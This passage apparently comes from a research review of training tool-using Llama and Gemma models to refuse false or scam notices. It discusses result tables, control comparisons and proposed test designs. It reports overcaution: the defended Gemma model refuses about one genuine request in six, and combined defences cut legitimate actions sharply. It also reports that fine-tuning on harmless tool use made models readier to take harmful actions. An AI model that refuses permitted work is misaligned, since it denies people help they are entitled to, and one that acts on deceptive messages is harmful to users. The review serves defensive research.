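| Gemma | Untrained | 0.868 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.975 |
| Gemma | Control | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
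| Gemma | Defended | 0.155 | 0.839 | 0.438 | 0.990 |

When the models rated credibility first, the refusal training greatly reduced harmful actions. Llama lost few legitimate actions, but Gemma refused about one genuine request in six. General caution can't explain the whole result, because the training also raised d′, calculated from the actions, from about 1.2 to 2.4 for Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma.

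The protection was weaker without the rating question. Compared with the control, harmful actions fell by 0.270 for Llama and 0.549 for Gemma, whereas they fell by 0.699 and 0.832 when the question was asked. The Llama result varied so much between the three training runs that its 95% interval included zero. The defended models depended on a question that was absent from their training and that users would rarely ask.

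Combining the training with a warning and examples reduced harmful actions further, to 0.129 for Llama and 0.074 for Gemma. But legitimate actions fell to 0.760 and 0.716, and the researchers advise against the combination.

### What the control reveals

The control models carried out more harmful actions than the untrained ones because training on genuine requests had made them use the tools more readily, whatever the message. For Llama, the defended model shows a reduction of 0.502 relative to the untrained model, which is the net change a developer would see. The reduction relative to the control is 0.699, which is a better estimate of the refusals' effect because it accounts for the control's readier use of the tools.

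Other studies have found similar side effects. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on harmless-looking examples of tool use can make models more likely to carry out harmful tasks. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), the original Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in 4.6% of tests, a version trained on harmless examples in 15.5%, and a version trained on adversarial examples in about 24%. More than half of the increase seen after adversarial training also appeared after harmless training, so without that comparison the researchers might have attributed all of it to the adversarial content.

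Raza and colleagues had no such control. The one Kanaan and colleagues used doesn't isolate recognition of falsehood, because the control model had no practice in refusing. A stricter comparison would include an equal number of refusals of true notices.

According to an appendix to the study, the model was trained only on the assistant's replies, not on the user's turns, which included the false notice. Every refusal was identical, with a choice to take no action followed by a fixed warning that the message might be false or a scam. Once the model had learnt that warning, it had little left to learn except when to use it. The task was therefore close to classification, and the model never practised explaining why a particular notice was false.

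The model may not have learnt to recognise falsehood either. In the researchers' printed example pair, a false notice announces a university closure and warns that students will lose financial aid unless they reapply by 5 pm. The genuine notice only announces that registration is open for a volunteer fair. A model could choose the right reply by responding to urgency and high stakes, much as fake-news detectors can rely on a sensational style. If the other pairs differ in the same way, relying on these cues would also work on many real scams, but it would fail on a dull false notice or an urgent genuine one.

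The tests used the same four tools as the training, and the researchers did not check whether the models' general abilities had changed. The result shows that refusals can carry over to real attacks in this setting, but not that the models got better at judging misinformation in other kinds of requests.

### Tests that would separate the two

A study of whether training on false claims teaches recognition would need at least these five tests:

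- True items must appear in the same format as the false ones, and be about as familiar and surprising. A test about beetroot and myopia should also include true claims about food and health that sound unlikely. Researchers can then report AUC and the criterion, along with the share of true items that the model rejects.
- Some items should come from topics absent from the training data, with scores for each topic before training as well as after it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* included a test of this general kind, checking whether training on illogical drug requests carried over to requests outside the training distribution.
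- Style must vary independently of truth. The test should include calm falsehoods and urgent true warnings, so that a model can't succeed by judging tone.
- The model should write freely as well as classify, and someone has to check the facts in what it writes. If the model can use tools, researchers should also record its actions, without first asking it to rate the claim.
- A matched control should have the same format and amount of training, but without the false claims. Repeating each training run several times would show whether the difference between the models is larger than the variation between runs.
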